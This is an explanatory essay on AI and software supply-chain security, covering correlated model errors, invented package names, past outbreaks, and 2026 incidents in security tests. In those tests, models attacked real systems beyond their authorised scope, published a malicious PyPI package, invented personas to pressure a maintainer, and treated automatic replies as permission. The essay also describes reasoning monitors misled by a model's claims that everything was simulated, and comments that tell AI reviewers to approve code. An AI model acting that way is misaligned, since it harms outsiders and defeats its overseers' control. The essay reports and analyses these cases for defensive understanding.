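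### From Windows to shared errors

In 2003, Dan Geer and six co-authors made monoculture a well-known idea in computer security with *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Nearly all desktop computers then ran Microsoft Windows, and the Blaster worm had spread through them that summer. Geer and his co-authors argued that a single flaw could bring down most of the world's computers at once, and that governments and companies should deliberately use a mixture of systems.

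Their argument involved an attacker, but a monoculture can do harm without one. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with setting out the theory for algorithms in 2021. They studied decision-makers, such as employers, who can all use the same scoring rule. Each may do best by using it, but if they all do, they can do worse as a group than if they had made their own, less accurate judgements, because they make the same mistakes.

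Using different models helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

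Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One pair of models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer could choose one as a fallback for the other without realising how alike they are.

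Correlated errors also weaken checks in which one model reviews another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes had become known. It measured each model's error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. But on this measure, the errors of sensible forecasters working independently would also be highly correlated, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. For example, two people who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have identical errors. The models may also have seen some of the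 outcomes in training.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes a similar point about the whole field. To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much agreement to expect, and on which questions and models to measure it. Kim and colleagues, for example, chose to compare models with random choice. But exam writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, so independent human candidates would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The finding that better models agree more is harder to explain this way, but the size of the excess agreement still depends on the baseline.

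It isn't yet clear how far developers could reduce shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, from November 2026, studies the theoretical limits on producing models that are each accurate and rarely wrong on the same cases. It cites earlier work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can reach conflicting conclusions about the same person.

None of these studies measured how often models are compromised together. A correlation of 0.8 between forecasting errors doesn't mean that a backdoor in one company's model has an 80% chance of being in another's. Shared mistakes affect security most directly when an attacker can predict and exploit them.

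### Package names that models invent

Coding models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. Anyone can register most unused names on PyPI or npm, so an attacker can prompt a model for code, note the nonexistent packages in its output and publish malware under their names. The next programmer who follows the same instructions installs the malware. The attacker doesn't have to contact that programmer or alter the model. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of real package names.

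Spracklen and colleagues published the first large study of package names invented by AI models, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and 576,000 samples of code. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open-weight models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names. The researchers took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In those runs, 43% of the names came back every time, so an attacker could predict many of them.

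In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked every package name they mentioned against the live registries. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages. The best did about as well as the best model of 2024, and the open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the commercial ones. Churilov tested only leading models, so smaller open-weight models may still be much worse.

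All five models invented 104 of the same package names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but about 42% of all the times a model mentioned an invented package. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four competing providers. Churilov estimated that a search on this scale would cost roughly $1,160. But outsiders can't register all of the shared names. When Churilov showed an earlier, longer list to PyPI and the security company Socket, their answers indicated that an attacker could still register 53 of the names, fewer than half. He suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials and documentation. If so, one provider can't solve the problem for the others by retraining its own model.

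Attackers don't seem to have made much use of this so far. Churilov accidentally left his list of shared names public for about six months, which let him test whether publication attracted registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case, but the groups were too small to reveal a modest effect. At least one of the registered packages contained malware, though some of the rest may belong to researchers or people protecting the names. The models still recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

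*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on people's own computers already exist on PyPI, as poor-quality placeholders or imitations of real packages. This is consistent with Churilov's 1%, because he counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it. Many of the 300 prompts in *Names Can Hurt* were also designed to trick the models. The result still shows that a tool can't protect programmers just by checking that a package exists.

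Familiar measures protect against attacks that use package names invented by AI models. A company that installs only packages from an approved list is as safe from invented names as from misspelt ones. The registries can also refuse dangerous names for everyone, as PyPI does with many of the shared ones. The attack therefore differs from typosquatting in scale. Typing errors scatter over many misspellings, while a model can give thousands of programmers the same wrong name.

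### What ordinary software already reached

A single compromise of ordinary software could cause widespread damage before language models came into use at work. NotPetya, which the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, began in June 2017 with a malicious update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. The malware then spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows, and made the machines it infected unusable. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

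After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, the malware wiped nearly all of Maersk's domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which parts of the network. They were designed to back one another up, but that didn't protect against losing them at the same time. Maersk recovered because a power cut in Ghana had taken one controller offline before the attack. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that an act of war had caused the loss. Merck won in two New Jersey courts and settled in 2024.

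Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j library, shows how much software can depend on one component. In December 2021, Google's engineers found that more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8% of those in the main Java index, depended on a vulnerable version. Most didn't use Log4j directly but relied on another package that did. A US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

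The largest of the three failures by number of machines was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its intruder-detection program, and Windows computers that received the update crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, and administrators had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed treatment and some banks couldn't take payments. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%.

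Earlier software provides a precedent for each part of the argument about AI. Microsoft said that the 8.5 million machines the Falcon update crashed were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. That implies a total of at least 850 million, so a single product with around a billion users is not new. Log4j was inside thousands of other products. Windows served airlines, hospitals and banks at the same time. Falcon ran in the core of the operating system, which gave it more control over a machine than most AI agents have.

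AI may still increase the damage by taking over judgements that employees used to make. A hospital can go back to paper for a day if its staff know how to work without the computer. If a model has been deciding for years which patients to see first, fewer staff may be able to do it well. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but the figures on users and derivatives don't measure it.

### One operator for everyone

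Running a model centrally also has security advantages. A provider with millions of customers can employ specialists whom few of them could afford. It can compare activity across accounts and notice, for instance, that a thousand unrelated programmers have received the same suspicious installation command, whereas each programmer would see only one odd suggestion. Once it knows about a problem, it can replace a hosted model for everyone at once.

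Suppose these advantages make the shared component ten times safer, cutting its chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% a year. The average number of failures among the 1,000 organisations then drops from 10 to 1, so each organisation is better off. The standard deviation is still about 32, ten times that of the independent organisations, because all 1,000 still fail when the component does. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether anyone outside the group could help them recover.

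The ability to update everyone at once also made the CrowdStrike outage so large. Companies can limit this danger by releasing an update to a small group first and watching for trouble. If Falcon's faulty update had first gone to only 1% of the machines it eventually broke, about 85,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike would have had good reason to stop.

A staged release works less well against a deliberate attack, because the attacker can keep anything from going wrong in the first group. SUNBURST did nothing for about two weeks, so it would have passed any trial shorter than that. A backdoor in a model can stay inactive until a rare trigger appears, so it can pass a trial of any length. The provider's view across customers helps when an attack produces many similar events, but much less when the attacker uses the backdoor against a single company.

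### Where more victims defeat a defence

Many defences don't depend on the number of victims. Checking a signature, pinning a version or restricting an agent's privileges protects an organisation regardless of what happens to others. More users require more checks in total, but each check takes no more effort and catches a tampered file just as well.

Other defences fail when too many organisations need them at the same time. If emergency response companies can help 50 of the 1,000 organisations at once, they will practically never run short while failures are independent. If all 1,000 fail together, 950 have to wait. The response companies could hire 20 times as many people, but the extra staff would have nothing to do in 99 years out of 100, and it isn't obvious who would pay them. Insurance and fallback suppliers have similar limits. If nearly everyone uses the shared component, there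 may be too few unaffected organisations to provide help at any price.

Greater reach also changes the threat model, the defenders' assumptions about who will attack them and with what resources. The cost of compromising a component often depends little on how many people use it, but the reward grows with every user. If a criminal can make $10 from each victim, an attack that costs $1 million is profitable only above 100,000 victims. Developers of a model with a few thousand users can reasonably prepare for opportunists, while those whose model has hundreds of millions have to expect attackers who will spend years on it, as Jia Tan did on XZ, or place someone inside the company. Security measures that are adequate for the first model may be inadequate for the second, even though both work in the same way.

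A large enough increase in scale can make a defence fail completely, but this was already true before AI. NotPetya overwhelmed Maersk's backups and led to years of litigation over insurance, and most of the estimated losses from the CrowdStrike outage were uninsured. Judged by reach alone, AI systems differ from ordinary software only in scale, and they hardly differ in number of users.

The reach of a compromise matters more when model weights are hard to examine. A company can't have someone read a shared model as it could a shared library, so it has more reason to rely on a second supplier. But competing developers train on much of the same public text, so one poisoned page could in principle affect both suppliers' models. Nobody has shown this happening to commercial models, and different filters and later training might well prevent it. Log4j was also hidden inside competing products,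 so this kind of shared dependency isn't new, but companies could search those products for it.

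## AI systems that carry out supply-chain attacks

People planned the SolarWinds, XZ and LiteLLM attacks and chose which victims to pursue. With AI, people can use models to attack faster and more cheaply, or a model can carry out an attack that nobody asked for. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra have to cover both cases.

### Attackers who use AI

In 2026, Amazon's investigators concluded with medium confidence that one North Korean group had compromised four npm packages. According to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, the group altered typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and axios, which programmers download more than 100 million times a week, in March 2026. The group first deceived a maintainer in every case except typo-crypto, which few people downloaded and which Amazon thinks was a rehearsal.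 The security company Wiz estimated that the altered debug and chalk packages affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

None of these attacks required AI, and Amazon doesn't say that the group used any. Amazon's claims about AI concern malicious packages in general. Reviewers used to catch many of these packages by their broken English, thin documentation or functions copied from earlier malware. A model can write tidy, well-commented code with convincing documentation, and invent maintainers and a change history for it. It can also rewrite the code in every copy, so scanners have no fixed pattern to look for.

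AI could greatly reduce the human labor needed for an attack like the one on XZ, which took about two years. One person can maintain only a few invented identities for that long, but a model could maintain hundreds. Many small projects are probably safe from this type of attack today only because they aren't worth two years of anyone's time.

Amazon gives no figure for how much AI has increased the number or speed of attacks. AWS found more than 150,000 malicious packages in one campaign, but that was token farming, in which people flood a package index to collect cryptocurrency rewards. The count therefore doesn't measure AI's effect or how many people lost anything.

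The closest measurement of what an AI supply-chain attack would cost comes from a test of a different type of attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no security staff, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended.

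Even so, costs of this order would matter in an attack like SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers may have installed the backdoor, and limited labour was probably one reason the attackers did not pursue most of them. At $168 an attempt, one attempt on each would cost about $3 million. This estimate is crude because most real networks are unlike Zero Energy and many have people monitoring them, but it suggests that a shortage of skilled labour may soon protect far fewer organisations.

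### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to read every new package and to look for flaws in their own software. But a model that reviews a package also reads whatever the attacker wrote in it. Amazon expects attackers to use comments and documentation to tell AI reviewers to approve the code. This is another use of prompt injection, and it affects only defenders who use a model as a reviewer.

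Amazon also describes packages that get past older checks without help from AI. Some attackers split the malicious behaviour among several packages that each look harmless. Others publish a clean package that later fetches its harmful part from a server, so pinning the version doesn't protect the customer. Some packages contain encrypted code but not the key, so even an analyst with all the source code can't reliably read it. The analyst can still reject such a package for being unreadable, as with other obfuscated code.

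Defenders may also find it hard to act as fast as attackers. A model might write a fix in minutes, but a hospital still has to test it and install it on machines that are in use. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the Zero Energy results by advising organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he acknowledged that none of his advice was new and said that the necessary tools already exist, but added, "What is new is the urgency". This describes a difference in scale, and it doesn't contradict his colleague David C, who was writing about attacks on models rather than attacks that people carry out with them.

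### The package that Mythos 5 published

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. One of the three incidents was a supply-chain attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

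In one run, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI for a fictional company's systems to install. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 obtained the security company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it had not picked the company as a target.

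Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was simulated. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on those statements. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, changing the evidence it received. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless.

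Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. It found nothing of similar severity apart from the three incidents and a fourth from January. This suggests such attacks are rare, though in few of those records would a model have had both an order to break into something and open internet access.

### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

Two days before Anthropic's disclosure, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security exercises on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

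In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The XZ attacker seems to have used the same method over two years, while all the activity at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI found no real-world harm but said that some attempts had come close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

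AISI, unlike Anthropic, had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI points out that the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI thinks this mistake contributed to the rule-breaking, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were sound.

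The numbers don't give a reliable rate, because one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort and the runs were not independent. That agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

AISI and Anthropic then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so one hypothesis was that it thought they were part of the simulation. To test this, AISI edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, and the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting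 real people*. A simple misunderstanding therefore can't be the whole explanation. The behaviour also varies greatly between models. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

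AISI next looked for the same behaviour in OpenAI's models, this time in simulations that could not harm anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how one AI model simulated the outside world while the model under test worked on a security exercise. The main measurements came from 90 scenarios. Most began with a summary of earlier work, like those agents receive when a task is too long for them to keep in full, so the researchers could start partway through a long task without running all of it.

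Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so 29.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3% of the time, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

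Unlike the other two models, Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Requiring a model to ask for approval is not a safeguard unless a person reads the request.

AISI considers the study's main weakness to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The rate on a real network could be higher or lower than 29.2%.

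### What the tests show about normal use

In all three cases, somebody had told the model to break into something, though nobody wanted it to attack outsiders. The results therefore don't show that an agent would begin a supply-chain attack while booking a flight or fixing a web page. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based on tests that include a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. AISI ranked the two models the other way round. Both results could be right, because a model may behave well on routine work but break a rule when that is the only way to finish a task.

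Anthropic found that the filters customers get with one of its released models would have blocked the attack on PyPI. However, a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed it, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Filters of this type are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

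*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) puts more weight on the incidents. It accepts that the conditions were unusual but argues that the incidents reveal what agents pursue when nothing outside the model stops them. The incidents show that capable models can carry out a supply-chain attack without anyone suggesting it, but not how often this would happen elsewhere, because the testers had combined a hard task, an order to attack and an open connection. The tests were also dangerous themselves, because the newest models often run in tests first, with the fewest safeguards, and Mythos 5's package ran on 15 real systems.

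### Attacks without an attacker

Security planning usually assumes a hostile person, so defenders ask who would gain from attacking them, how much an attack would cost and whether the threat of prosecution might deter it. These questions would not have helped the security company whose scanner ran Mythos 5's package, because nobody wanted anything from the company. A small project may be safe from criminals because it has too few users to make an attack profitable, but an agent trying to finish a task doesn't need the attack to be profitable. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", in which an agent grants a request in a way that nobody wanted.

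Defenders also tend to assume that a component does only what its makers built it to do, or what an attacker altered it to do. Signatures, build records and reproducible builds help detect alteration, but nobody had altered Mythos 5, so it could have passed all these checks. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this serious, and when the company later searched the training for a cause, it could not identify a single one. Its engineers faced the same difficulty as people who look for a backdoor in a model's weights.

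Other old defences work whether or not anyone is hostile. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. PyPI could remove the package, and the maintainer could refuse the malicious code, without knowing who or what had sent it. For their targets, these attacks differ from earlier ones at most in scale. But an organisation that runs an agent can no longer rule out an attack from inside by proving that nobody has tampered with the agent, so it has to rely on isolation and monitoring. AISI warns that both could become less reliable as models improve, and OpenAI's models had already escaped from one isolated test through a previously unknown flaw.

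### The Morris worm

Long before language models, software caused harm that nobody intended. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly and expose weak security. When the worm reached a machine, it checked whether another copy was already running there. Morris expected administrators to fake a positive answer to keep the worm out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. A computer reached 70 times would have about ten extra copies, and the load made many machines unusable. A widely repeated estimate, which was little more than a guess, put the number of affected machines at 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time.

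The Morris worm shows that unintended attacks predate AI. But Morris did intend to break into other people's computers, while the staff at Anthropic and AISI intended neither break-ins nor damage. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because the law required an intent to enter without permission, not an intent to do damage.

The worm also did only what its code specified. Teams at Berkeley and MIT analyzed it within days and worked out how it got in. Because every copy used the same few methods, the same fixes stopped them all. By contrast, nobody wrote the steps that led Mythos 5 to PyPI, so there is no faulty line of code to correct, and another run might take a different route.

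Further training may only make the behaviour less frequent. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to changes in training. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real internet.
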